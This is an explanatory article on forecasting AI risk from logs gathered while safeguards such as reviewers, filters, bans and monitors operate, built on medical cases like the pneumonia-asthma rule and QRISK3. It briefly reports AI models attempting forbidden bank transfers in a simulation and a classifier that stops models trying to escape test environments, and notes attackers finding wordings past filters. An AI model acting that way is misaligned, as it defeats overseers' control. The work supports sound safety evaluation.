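# Forecasting AI risk from evaluation data recorded under safeguards

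## Why a low recorded risk may depend on the safeguards

AI companies and outside evaluators use tests and logs of real use to estimate how often an AI system causes harm. They usually collect these data while safeguards are in place. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system; many developers call it a "mitigation." If the safeguards later weaken or disappear, forecasts based on the measured rate of harm can be much too low. Treatment is the counterpart in medicine, which has the same problem because most patients in hospital records were receiving care when their outcomes were recorded.

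### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known medical case comes from a University of Pittsburgh project in the 1990s, which aimed to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by finding as many patients as possible who could safely stay at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults in 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They used 9,847 of the records to build eight statistical models that predicted from a patient's condition on arrival whether the patient would survive the hospital stay, and kept the other 4,352 for testing. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died, so these patients seemed suitable for treatment at home.

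One of the project's methods produced its predictions as readable if-then rules. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that, on one of the pneumonia datasets, it learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. A doctor would expect the opposite, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually put asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly into intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. If those patients were sent home instead, they would lose the care that kept their recorded risk low.

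In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also have a lower death rate because they tend to seek help sooner. That part of their advantage might remain if the policy changed, since they would presumably still seek help early. The death rate alone does not show how much of the advantage comes from seeking help early and how much comes from intensive care.

Testing the models on fresh records could not expose the problem. The 4,352 test patients had been through the same hospitals and received the same kind of care, so a model scored better if it rated asthmatics as low risk. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says such a model is good for a health insurer, who presumably wants to know what happens to patients under usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. In Pittsburgh, a rule that people could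 read exposed the problem. The project's neural networks were more accurate and had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect them for others like it. The team judged them too risky for real patients and instead used logistic regression, a simpler method whose asthma term they could see and correct.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on data from the same 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar patterns in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that early or aggressive care explained those two as well.

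Nobody in this example counted deaths among asthmatic patients who were sent home, so the claim that they would have fared worse there is a medical judgement, though a very plausible one.

### An assumption stated and then forgotten

In their discussion, the Pittsburgh researchers, Cooper and colleagues, acknowledged the methodological assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying under hospital care would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They needed this assumption because their database included nobody treated at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have provided the ideal data, but they ruled it out as unethical because some severely ill people would have been assigned to home treatment. They suggested instead randomising which doctors received the model's advice and comparing their patients' outcomes.

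Two years earlier, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had stated the same assumption for the project's rule-learning work in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). A model trained only on inpatients could not really sort people into "admit" and "outpatient therapy", so they renamed its two classes "high risk" and "low risk", meaning the risk of dying in hospital.

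Most later retellings omit the assumption. Caruana, an author of the 1997 paper, does not mention it in the 2015 account, which proposes deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) also omit it in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, where they call the case a "canonical example" of confounding. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) object to this version in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*. They argue that the main error was using data on how likely patients were to survive with usual inpatient care to predict how likely they were to survive without it. Adjusting the weight on asthma, and on whatever else looks odd, does not correct that error.

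Lasko and his co-authors seem to be right about this, although they are a little hard on the 2015 paper, which says the neural networks were rejected for fear of further hidden patterns. The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. Someone who knows about the assumption will ask what evidence supports it, while someone who blames bad data will look for cleaner data. Cleaner data would not have helped because, as Tal (2023) points out in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, there is no reason to think that anybody had miscounted the deaths.

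In a later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), the Pittsburgh group used data on 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. Dire outcomes now included severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as well as death. Of 686 test patients, the best model would have sent 394 home, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. That is a lower rate than among the 280 patients whom doctors had treated at home, five of whom (1.8%) had one.

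But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know how these people would have done at home, and assumed they would have done the same. Subtracting the paper's other figures shows that three of the five dire outcomes were in this group. If home treatment had doubled the group's risk, the rate across all 394 would have been 2.0%, and the model's small advantage over the doctors would have disappeared.

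The counts are too small for the calculation to settle anything, and the researchers called their own analysis preliminary. In their favor, the model controlled for many patient features and recommended home treatment only where the risk was near 1%. They also cited a trial with 1,743 patients in which giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming anyone's wellbeing. The trial is decent evidence about the average patient but weaker evidence about asthmatics, because a clinician who knows that a patient has asthma can ignore a reassuring score. An assumption of this kind can hold for most people and still fail badly for the few whom the existing care protected most.

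Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) restate the 1997 assumption in *The risks of risk assessment* and call it false. They find a weakness similar to the pneumonia case in QRISK3, a calculator that UK primary care uses when deciding who should take statins to prevent cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored statins that people started taking during follow-up, so a person can look low-risk because similar people later received the drug.

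### Safeguards on AI systems, and how they change

An AI company reading its own logs is in roughly the position of the Pittsburgh researchers, with several treatments running at once:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests.
- Input and output filters are separate programs that scan what users send and what the model produces, and block whatever looks dangerous.
- Account bans shut out users whom the company has caught misusing the system.
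- Human approval makes an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, wait for a person's consent before it takes certain actions.
- Restricted access keeps a model, or its riskier functions, for vetted users.

*Recorded risk* is the rate of harm in data gathered while the existing safeguards were working. *No-safeguard risk* is the rate of harm there would have been in the same cases if one particular safeguard had never acted and the others had stayed in place. The medical equivalent is untreated risk. For example, an agent that loses its human reviewer still has its refusal training, so the no-safeguard risk for the reviewer is the risk with that training in place.

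A *safeguard change* is any weakening, strengthening, replacement or removal of a safeguard after the data were recorded. Some changes are deliberate, such as when a company loosens a filter that blocks too many harmless requests or replaces its human reviewers with an automated monitor. If it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run the model without the company's filters and bans, and can try to train the refusals away. Other changes happen without the company choosing them, such as when reviewers get tired and approve everything, or attackers find a wording that gets past an unchanged filter.

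Under the plan to treat pneumonia at home, asthmatics would have lost intensive care but still had oral antibiotics, so the plan would have changed their treatment rather than ended it. Similarly, people often need a forecast of AI risk under different safeguards rather than under none, so an analyst has to specify which safeguards, if any, the forecast assumes before estimating the risk.

The pneumonia case is evidence about hospital records, and applying it to AI logs is an argument by analogy. The distortion arises from the same arithmetic in both, but its size in any real AI system has to be measured.

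### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a company's AI agent carries out 9,000 routine tasks, such as filing documents, and 1,000 sensitive ones, such as making payments. Without a reviewer, the agent would cause harm in 0.1% of the routine tasks and 10% of the sensitive ones. A human reviewer steps in on 10% of the routine tasks and 90% of the sensitive ones, and prevents 90% of the harm in those tasks.

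| | Routine | Sensitive | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| No-safeguard risk | 0.1% | 10% | 1.09% |
| Expected harms without the reviewer | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Share of tasks on which the reviewer steps in | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Expected harms with the reviewer | 8.19 | 19 | 27.19 |
| Recorded risk | 0.091% | 1.9% | 0.27% |

The sensitive tasks account for nearly all of the difference. Without the reviewer, they would cause 100 harms, 90 of them in tasks that the reviewer checks. The reviewer prevents 81 of those 90 and misses nine. Another ten occur in tasks that the reviewer never sees, so 19 harms remain. Anyone who has only the logs will estimate the agent's risk at 0.27%. If the company removes the reviewer because it takes that figure as proof that the reviewer is no longer needed, it should expect a risk of 1.09%, four times as high.

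The general formula is:

recorded risk = Σₓ p(x) · r₀(x) · [1 − e(x)(1 − k(x))]

Here x is a type of case, and the sum runs over all types. The share of cases of type x is p(x), their no-safeguard risk is r₀(x), and the chance that the safeguard acts on such a case is e(x). The relative risk k(x) is the fraction of the no-safeguard risk that remains when the safeguard acts. In the example, k is 0.1 for both types.

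For each type of task, the safeguard applies to a fraction e of the cases, which carry a risk of k · r₀. The remaining 1 − e carry the full r₀. The recorded risk is therefore r₀ · [e · k + (1 − e)], which simplifies to r₀ · [1 − e(1 − k)]. For sensitive tasks, the bracket equals 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, so the recorded risk is about a fifth of the true risk. For routine tasks, the bracket equals 0.91, so the recorded risk is close to the true risk.

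This version of the formula requires that, within each type, the cases the safeguard acts on are no more dangerous to begin with than the cases it leaves alone. If a reviewer is good at spotting the most dangerous payments within a type, this condition fails, and the analyst must divide the payments into narrower types.

Which tasks a safeguard acts on matters as much as how often it acts. The reviewer steps in on only 1,800 of the 10,000 tasks. If the reviewer had chosen those tasks at random, the expected harms would be about 91, and the recorded risk of 0.91% would be close to the no-safeguard figure of 1.09%. The fourfold gap arises because the reviewer concentrates on the dangerous tasks, as a good reviewer should. A manager who hears only that the reviewer steps in on 18% of tasks may therefore underestimate how much difference review makes.

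Smaller changes to the safeguards also affect the forecast. If the reviewer falls behind and covers only half of the sensitive tasks, the expected harms rise from 27 to 63. If the reviewer starts to cover every sensitive task, they fall from 27 to 18, and a forecast based on the old logs is too high.

The same formula accounts for the asthma rule. Without the reviewer, a sensitive task is 100 times as dangerous as a routine one, but its recorded risk is only about 21 times as high. If the reviewer steps in on every sensitive task and prevents 99.5% of the harm, the recorded risk for sensitive tasks falls to 0.05%, below the 0.091% for routine ones. A company that relied on those logs to save money on review would stop reviewing the sensitive tasks first.

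The overall rate of harm doesn't reveal this, because a second agent with no reviewer and a 1.82% risk on sensitive tasks would also produce 27 harms in 10,000 tasks. To tell the two agents apart, an analyst needs e and k for each type of task. A company can log e by noting when the reviewer stepped in. Finding k is harder because the data contain no record of the harms that the reviewer prevented. Correction methods therefore either rely on the tasks that the reviewer left alone or use a measurement of the reviewer's effect from another source.

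## Stating which risk is to be forecast

An analyst who knows how often a reviewer steps in on each type of task, and how much harm this prevents, can calculate several risks from the same logs, each correct for a different question. The analyst has to choose which risk to estimate before making any corrections to the data. Statisticians call the exact quantity to be estimated, including what it assumes about safeguards or treatment, the *estimand*.

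*Prediction meets causal inference* (Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) separates four questions that a clinical risk model may answer. It adapts them from a European Medicines Agency guideline, which lists five ways to deal with patients who start an extra treatment partway through a drug trial. The paper leaves out the one that concerns only patients who would never start the extra treatment, because it has no ready counterpart in a risk model.

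### Four questions about the same patient

Suppose a patient is untreated when a doctor makes a prediction. Let T be the time until the harmful event, V the time until treatment starts, h the length of the forecast period, and X what the doctor knows about the patient at that point. Epidemiologists call treatment that starts after the prediction and before the outcome *treatment drop-in*. The four questions differ in how they deal with it.

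*Ignore treatment* is the simplest:

P(T ≤ h | X)

QRISK3, the UK calculator for heart attacks and strokes, estimates the chance that a patient has one of these events within a set period, whether or not the patient starts treatment along the way. The estimate holds for new patients only if doctors keep treating each kind of patient about as often as they did in the original data. Recorded risk is the equivalent for an AI system.

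The *composite* question counts the treatment itself as an outcome:

P(min(T, V) ≤ h | X)

Here min(T, V) is the time of the event or the treatment, whichever comes first. Cardiologists, for example, may predict the combined risk of cardiovascular death, a heart attack, or a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery. Counting the procedure makes sense if most patients who had it would otherwise have had a heart attack. The forecast again assumes an unchanged treatment policy, and will be too low in a hospital that performs the procedure more readily.

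Under *while untreated*, an event counts only if it happens before treatment:

P(T ≤ h, T < V | X)

The standard example is the risk of dying on the waiting list for a liver transplant. Deaths after the transplant do not count. If a hospital starts transplanting sooner, fewer patients die waiting, so a forecast from the old data is too high.

Finally, the *hypothetical* question takes the treatment away:

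P(T^(v=∞) ≤ h | X)

The superscript sets the treatment time to infinity, so T^(v=∞) is when the event would happen if treatment never came. Fertility doctors use this definition when they estimate a couple's chance of conceiving without IVF. The resulting risk is untreated risk, the counterpart of no-safeguard risk, and it does not depend on how often doctors will treat patients in future. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore consider it the only one of the four that can inform a decision to start the treatment. But nobody has observed what would happen if no patient were treated, so estimating this risk relies on exchangeability, consistency and positivity, the assumptions under which untreated patients can stand in for treated ones.

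### Four answers for a kidney patient

The researchers applied all four questions to data from NECOSAD, a Dutch study of people with kidney failure. The data covered 2,045 adults who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007 and were followed until 2015. The event was death and the treatment was a kidney transplant. During follow-up, 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant.

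For a 50-year-old starting hemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood outside the body, the ten-year risks were:

| Question | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| Ignore treatment: death, with transplants as usual | 43% |
| Composite: death or transplant | 95% |
| While untreated: death before any transplant | 34% |
| Hypothetical: death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |

These figures fit together. Of 100 such patients, about 34 die without a transplant and about 61 receive one, which leaves five alive and still on dialysis. About nine of the 61 then die within the ten years, bringing the deaths to 43. Without transplants there would be 59 to 62 deaths, so the transplants prevent roughly 16 to 19. (The sums are approximate because the researchers fitted the models separately.)

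A health service planning its dialysis places would want the composite figure, since it shows how many patients will still need dialysis. The figure is nearly useless for judging which patients are in danger of dying. The composite curves for patients aged 50 and 70 were very similar, because younger patients are less likely to die but more likely to get a transplant.

The researchers offered the numbers as an illustration, from a model with only two predictors and no uncertainty intervals. The range of 59–62% is narrow because all four methods used the same records. If transplant teams favored fitter patients in ways the records don't show, all four estimates would be too high.

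### The AI agent and a fifth question

For the invented AI agent from the earlier example, the *ignore treatment* risk is the recorded 0.27%, or 27 harms in 10,000 tasks. About 18 of those harms occur on tasks where the reviewer does not step in, so the *while untreated* risk is 0.18%. Adding the 1,800 tasks on which the reviewer steps in to these 18 gives a *composite* risk of 18.2%. The *hypothetical* risk, with no reviewer, is 1.09%. Two honest analysts could therefore report risks that differ by a factor of a hundred for the same agent in the same month.

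A company that plans to cut review without ending it needs the risk under a stated new policy, which none of these answers gives. Van Geloven and colleagues mention this possibility, with the example of treatment that starts after a year, but do not pursue it. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write the general form as E[Y(a) | X], the expected outcome for a person with characteristics X if somebody sets the treatment to a. Their examples are a patient's risk after starting statins, after improving their lifestyle, and after changing nothing, which models like QRISK3 cannot estimate separately.

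For the agent, the analyst takes the formula for recorded risk and replaces the old coverage, e(x), with the planned coverage. If the reviewer covers 50% of sensitive tasks instead of 90% and nothing else changes, the sensitive tasks cause 55 harms and the routine ones about eight, so the risk is 0.63%. The other answers change as well:

| Question | Current review | Half of sensitive tasks reviewed | No reviewer |
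|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | 0.27% | 0.63% | 1.09% |
| Composite | 18.2% | 14.6% | 1.09% |
| While untreated | 0.18% | 0.58% | 1.09% |
| Hypothetical | 1.09% | 1.09% | 1.09% |

When the reviewer leaves, the composite risk (incidents plus interventions) falls by 94% even though the agent does more harm, because interventions made up nearly all of the total. A manager tracking this figure might conclude that the agent had become safer.

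Counts of blocked attempts also do not reliably predict the harm that would follow without the block. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open-weight models control of a simulated bank ledger with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. The software blocked forbidden transfers in one set-up and allowed them in another. On scenarios that needed some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases with the block on, but completed a violation in only 41% with the block off. The researchers reasonably conclude that guardrails can hide a tendency to break the rules, since a count of completed transfers would miss every blocked attempt. But using the 82% as the no-safeguard risk would have overstated that risk by a factor of two. The two rates come from separate runs of one simulated task,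 so the factor of two is weak evidence about other systems.

The description of a new policy must also say how long the policy lasts. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, distinguish the risk if a patient goes untreated now, E[Y(A₀ = 0) | X₀], from the risk if the patient is never treated, E[Y(Ā = 0) | X₀]. A₀ is treatment at the start, and Ā is the whole sequence of treatment decisions. The first risk can look reassuringly low because many patients who go untreated now start treatment soon afterwards. In the seminar *Prediction under interventions*, van Geloven (2024) raised the same problem with the phrase "decides not to use" blood-pressure medication, which leaves open whether the patient may start tomorrow. Similarly, launching an agent without a reviewer and hiring one after the first bad incident is a different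 policy from running it without one for a year.

A policy may not be carried out as written. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates a model's use, the clinician's decision and the treatment that follows, because clinicians may modify a recommendation and an intended treatment may never happen. Similarly, a company may order review of half its sensitive tasks but review fewer, so the forecast should specify whether 50% is the share ordered or the share expected to be reviewed.

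### Published models that answered another question

In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) built QRISK3 from the records of 7.89 million patients in England who had no cardiovascular disease and were not taking statins when follow-up began. They ignored later statin use, so the score estimates risk when some patients start statins as usual. NICE, which issues treatment guidelines for the health service in England, tells doctors to offer a statin to people whose ten-year score is 10% or more, but for that decision a doctor needs the patient's risk without a statin.

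"Statins as usual" is also hard to define here, because the records run from 1998 to 2015 and new guidelines lowered the risk threshold for statins in July 2014. The score therefore reflects a mixture of past policies. *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing* examines the effects of the 2014 change.

The error seems to be small, however. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (Xu, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) covers 1.7 million people in England, about 14% of whom started statins during follow-up. The researchers built their own models with and without an allowance for those statins, based on trial findings that statins cut risk by 25%. Among 65-year-olds, the allowance raised the average predicted ten-year risk from 17.3% to 18.5% in men and from 9.9% to 10.4% in women. Although the women's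 average crossed the 10% threshold, few people changed risk category, and the researchers found little effect on treatment decisions.

That is somewhat reassuring about QRISK3 but less so about AI agents. Statins reached a minority of these patients and cut those patients' risk by a quarter, whereas the hypothetical reviewer reaches 90% of the sensitive tasks and removes 90% of the harm in them. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) proposed a successor, QR4, which kept the criticised design. It again excluded people on statins at the start but made no allowance for those who began taking them later.

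Mismatches of this kind were common in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 models published by early May 2020. Developers recommended 21 of them for treatment decisions without an analysis that could support that use. They had counted treatment as part of the outcome in four cases, mentioned it without accounting for it in five, and not mentioned it in 12. Another seven papers were unclear about which risk they estimated. Only five had a clear match, all for composite outcomes, and none of the 33 used the hypothetical question. Van Geloven and colleagues describe similar gaps in 16 models of death on dialysis. For five of these, the developers did not report how they had handled transplants.

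Prosepe and her co-authors estimated the answers to the four questions from the records of 22,251 Dutch hospital patients with Covid-19, with admission to intensive care as the treatment. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, the estimated 28-day risk was 46% for *composite*, 40% for *ignore treatment*, 39% for *hypothetical* and 33% for *while untreated*. If intensive care saves lives, the *hypothetical* risk should be above 40%. The researchers attributed the error mostly to missing information, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen, that affects both a patient's danger and the decision to admit them to intensive care. Missing information of this kind can make a forecast wrong even when the forecaster has chosen the right question.

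### If the safeguards will stay

A company might reply that it has no intention of removing its reviewer, so the recorded risk is the right one to forecast and 1.09% applies only to a situation that will never occur. Some statisticians take a similar view of hypothetical estimands in medicine and advise their colleagues to "stick to this world".

The company has a point. An analyst can estimate recorded risk from the logs without the untestable assumptions required for the hypothetical question, and a team deciding how many staff it needs to handle incidents should use that estimate. *The risks of risk assessment*, by van Geloven and colleagues, likewise suggests that standard clinical models could be used for care planning and psychological support, where nobody uses the score to choose a treatment.

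However, recorded risk is a good forecast only if the safeguards, the users and the coverage all stay the same. Coverage can fall without anyone deciding to cut it, and the risk then rises just as it does under the planned cut. Other changes can also raise the risk while the company keeps its reviewer:

- If the reviewer steps in as often as before but is tired and prevents only half of the harm instead of 90%, the risk is 0.64%.
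- If new customers raise the number of sensitive tasks from 1,000 to 3,000 in every 10,000, the risk is 0.63%, even with the same share of each type reviewed.

The example with new customers is optimistic because the reviewer would have to step in on 3,400 tasks instead of 1,800. If the reviewer can handle only the same 900 routine and 900 sensitive tasks as before, the risk reaches 2.25%. This is about twice the no-safeguard risk of 1.09%, which is not an upper limit here because it applies to the original mix of tasks.

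Data can also reflect protection that future users will not have. According to *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025), this happens in drug assessment when patients in a trial's comparison group switch to the new drug. A health service deciding whether to adopt the drug wants to know how patients do without it. Outside the trial, patients cannot switch because the drug is not yet available. A developer's tests have the same defect if they are run with the developer's filters on and a customer will run the model without those filters.

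The company's reply fails completely if the forecast will help decide whether to keep the safeguard, because the low figure is already based on the assumption that the safeguard will stay.

### What to write down first

It helps to settle the question before collecting or analysing any data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends something similar for safety tests: a laboratory should work out which claims a test of a given size could support before running it. Van Geloven's seminar lists the parts of a prediction estimand as the population, the moment of use, the outcome and its time horizon, the predictors, and the intervention. Adapted to a safeguard change, the list becomes:

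- Which safeguard will change, and what happens to the others. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, notes that evaluators may deliberately relax selected safeguards to observe behavior that these would suppress, so test results and usage logs for the same model may come from different sets of safeguards.
- What the change is, including the old and new coverage, when it begins, and whether anyone may reverse it after an incident.
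- Which population of users and tasks the forecast is for, and whether the mix matches the recorded one.
- Which harm counts, and in particular whether blocked attempts and interventions do.
- What period the forecast covers, and whether the risk is per task, per user or per month.

For the invented agent, a forecaster might state the risk as "the share of tasks that will cause actual harm over the next three months if the customers and mix of tasks stay the same, the reviewer actually covers 50% of sensitive tasks throughout, and every other safeguard stays as it is." On the figures above, that share is 0.63%.

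## Tracing how safeguards shaped the data

To forecast 0.63% for the agent with reduced review, the analyst had to know how the reviewer had affected the old records. This was easy in the invented example because one safeguard acted on known types of task and the log contained every task and every harm. Real safeguards may also affect which cases enter the log, or whether anyone learns how a case ended.

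### Listing the safeguards

The work starts with a list of every safeguard that operated at any time while the company was collecting the data, with the dates when each one started, stopped or changed. Limits that outsiders set, such as a website's login page, belong on the list too. For each entry, the analyst asks:

- What triggers the safeguard?
- What does the record contain after it acts, and can a reader tell that it acted?
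- Does it affect who uses the system, or what they ask for?
- Does it affect whether anyone finds out that harm occurred?
- Have the developers changed the model because of what earlier data contained?

For common safeguards, the first two answers might be:

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What the record contains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request | A refusal, but not the answer the model would otherwise have given |
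| Output filter | The model's answer | The blocked answer, if the company keeps it |
| Account ban | The user's past behavior | Nothing more from that account |
| Human approval | A proposed action | The rejected action, but not what it would have led to |
| Restricted access | The user's identity | Nothing from people outside the vetted group |

Sometimes a reader cannot tell that a safeguard acted. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, users could not see some of its safeguards acting. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to another model, Opus 4.8. Anyone outside the company who logged Fable 5's answers before that change could not have worked out how often those safeguards acted.

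The next step is to draw a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Safeguards commonly affect the recorded data in six ways, and a single safeguard may affect it in several of them. Epidemiologists developed most of this reasoning using medical data. Apart from the incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the AI examples below are invented.

### The safeguard prevents the harm

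An agent proposes a payment to a fraudster, the reviewer rejects it, and the log gains one more harmless task:

sensitive task → harm

sensitive task → reviewer steps in → less harm

Removing the reviewer cuts only the second path. The reviewer is a *mediator*, a variable that lies on the path between a cause and its effect. Intensive care was a mediator in the pneumonia records, where it lay between asthma and survival.

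Mediators also make it harder to measure how much a safeguard helps. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a model of Covid-19 deaths, based on the primary care records of more than 17 million UK adults, in which smokers had a lower risk of dying than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it compared smokers with non-smokers who had the same diseases and left out some of the harm from smoking. The model's developers had warned against interpreting it causally, but some policymakers did so anyway, and France nearly excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

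Needing approval might lead the agent's users to split large payments into small ones, which do less damage when they go wrong. An analyst who compares reviewed and unreviewed payments of the same size would miss that benefit and underestimate the reviewer's effect. It is safer to adjust only for factors that were fixed before the safeguard could influence them.

### The safeguard acts mostly on dangerous cases

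A good reviewer concentrates on dangerous tasks, so the danger of a task affects both whether the reviewer steps in and whether harm follows:

danger of the task → reviewer steps in

danger of the task → harm

A *confounder* is a factor that causes both the treatment and the outcome. *Confounding by indication* is the distortion that arises when treatments or safeguards go mainly to the cases people already think are most dangerous. It made asthmatics look safe in the pneumonia records, but it can also make a useful treatment look harmful.

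PREDICT, a set of equations based on primary care data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. One of its inputs is whether the person takes drugs to lower blood pressure. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120. Her estimated risk was 11% if she was on the drugs and 8% if she was not. (The published version from 2025 describes a 75-year-old with a higher cholesterol ratio, whose risks are 15% and 11%.)

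This does not show that she would be better off without her medication. The most likely explanation is that many people on the drugs had a history of high blood pressure, which PREDICT does not include and which raises their risk even after treatment. Dropping everyone on the drugs from the data would not solve the problem, because the equations would then be based on people healthy enough not to need the drugs, and would still put her risk at about 8%.

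The invented agent shows the same reversal:

| Risk of harm | Reviewed tasks | Unreviewed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Sensitive | 1% | 10% |
| All | 0.51% | 0.22% |

Review cuts the risk by 90% for both types of task, but reviewed tasks as a whole cause harm more than twice as often as unreviewed ones because half of the reviewed tasks are sensitive and almost none of the others are. Review would look harmful in the bottom row unless the reviewer prevented at least about 96% of the harm. An analyst who used the unreviewed tasks to predict the risk without a reviewer would forecast 0.22%, a fifth of the true 1.09%, and would expect removing the reviewer to make the agent slightly safer.

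Splitting the tasks by type removes the distortion here because the reviewer goes by type alone. PREDICT's developers could have split their patients the same way only if they had included the earlier diagnosis. Likewise, if a human reviewer stops a payment because the recipient's name looks odd and the log doesn't record the name, analysts can't adjust for it.

### The safeguard removes people or requests

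When a reviewer rejects a payment, the payment stays in the log as a task that did no harm. When a company bans a user, everything that the user would have done afterwards is missing:

attempted misuse → ban → no further requests in the log

Suppose that 50 of a company's 10,000 users would each send 20 harmful requests a month, and the company bans 40 of those 50 before they send any. The log then contains 200 harmful requests instead of 1,000. The ban has changed p(x), the mix of cases in the formula for recorded risk, so an analyst who knew exactly how the remaining safeguards treat the remaining users still couldn't recover the other 800 requests. If the company later publishes the model's weights, the banned users can use the model again.

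Other users leave on their own. A user who is refused three times may give up or try another company's model. The company can count its bans, but it cannot tell from its logs whether a user left because of refusals or lost interest.

When access is restricted, the data leave out people who were never let in. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies included only patients who had received ECMO, although the main stated aim of 11 was to help decide who should start it. A company would make the same error if it used logs from vetted security professionals to decide whether to open a hacking tool to everyone.

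Removing people can also create false patterns among those who remain. Several models built only on heart patients have found that obese patients were less likely to die than others. Van Geloven and her co-authors suggest that this is because obesity is a major cause of heart problems, so a heart patient who is not obese is more likely to have some other cause, perhaps a genetic one, that is more dangerous:

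obesity → heart condition ← other risk factors → death

A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a *collider*. Obesity and the other risk factors may be unrelated in the general population, but they become linked when an analyst looks only at people with a heart condition. Gaining weight would not change a heart patient's other risk factors.

A ban can be a collider too. Suppose that 1,000 users ask about dangerous chemistry and 1,000 do not, and that 10% of each group word their requests evasively. Of the evasive users, 20% misuse the system, compared with 1% of everyone else, and the topic itself makes no difference. The company bans every user who both asks about chemistry and is evasive:

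chemistry questions → ban ← evasive wording → misuse

Among the users who remain, 1% of those who ask about chemistry misuse the system, compared with 2.9% of the rest, so chemistry questions now look like a sign of safety. If the company lifts the ban for that reason, the misuse rate among users who ask about chemistry will rise to 2.9%.

A collider may also have contributed to the odd result for smokers. Leaving out the harm smoking does through respiratory disease could make smoking look harmless, but would not alone make it look protective. According to the 2024 preprint, non-smokers with a respiratory disease are more likely than smokers with the same disease to have some underlying factor, such as a genetic one, that also raises the risk of dying from Covid-19. That would make the smokers look better by comparison.

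### The safeguard ends the run

Some safeguards stop the agent's whole task before anyone can see how it would have turned out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspect ones, which looks for signs that a model is trying to break out of its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. When it flags such an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human:

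suspicious action → run ends → outcome unknown

Statisticians call ending runs early censoring. It causes little bias when runs end for unrelated reasons, such as a power cut, because the remaining runs are still a fair sample. This classifier ends the runs that look most dangerous, so the remaining runs are not a fair sample.

Suppose that a company carries out 1,000 runs, the classifier ends 40 of them, and 10 of the other 960 cause harm. Dropping the 40 gives a risk of 1.04%, and counting them as harmless gives 1%. If all 40 would have ended in harm, the risk is 5%. In general, with n runs, h observed harms and c runs that the safeguard cut short, the risk without that safeguard lies between

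h / n and (h + c) / n

The true value is probably well below the upper limit, because many suspicious actions come to nothing. In the simulated bank ledger of Yu, Carroll and Bentley, blocked attempts were twice as common as completed violations, which is a small piece of evidence for that. The data on these runs cannot narrow the range further. That would require letting similar runs continue where they could do no damage.

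### Only flagged cases get checked

The idea of *verification bias* comes from the study of diagnostic tests. Doctors usually judge a quick test, such as a blood test, against a more reliable one, such as a biopsy. Biopsies are unpleasant and expensive, so doctors tend to order them for patients whose quick test was positive.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the quick test is positive for 80 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. All 170 patients who test positive have a biopsy, but only a tenth of the 830 who test negative do. Those 83 include two of the 20 cases that the quick test missed. The biopsies therefore confirm 82 cases, and because the quick test found 80 of them, it appears to detect 98% of cases when it really detects 80%. It also appears to give a correct negative result to only 47% of healthy patients, when the real figure is 90%.

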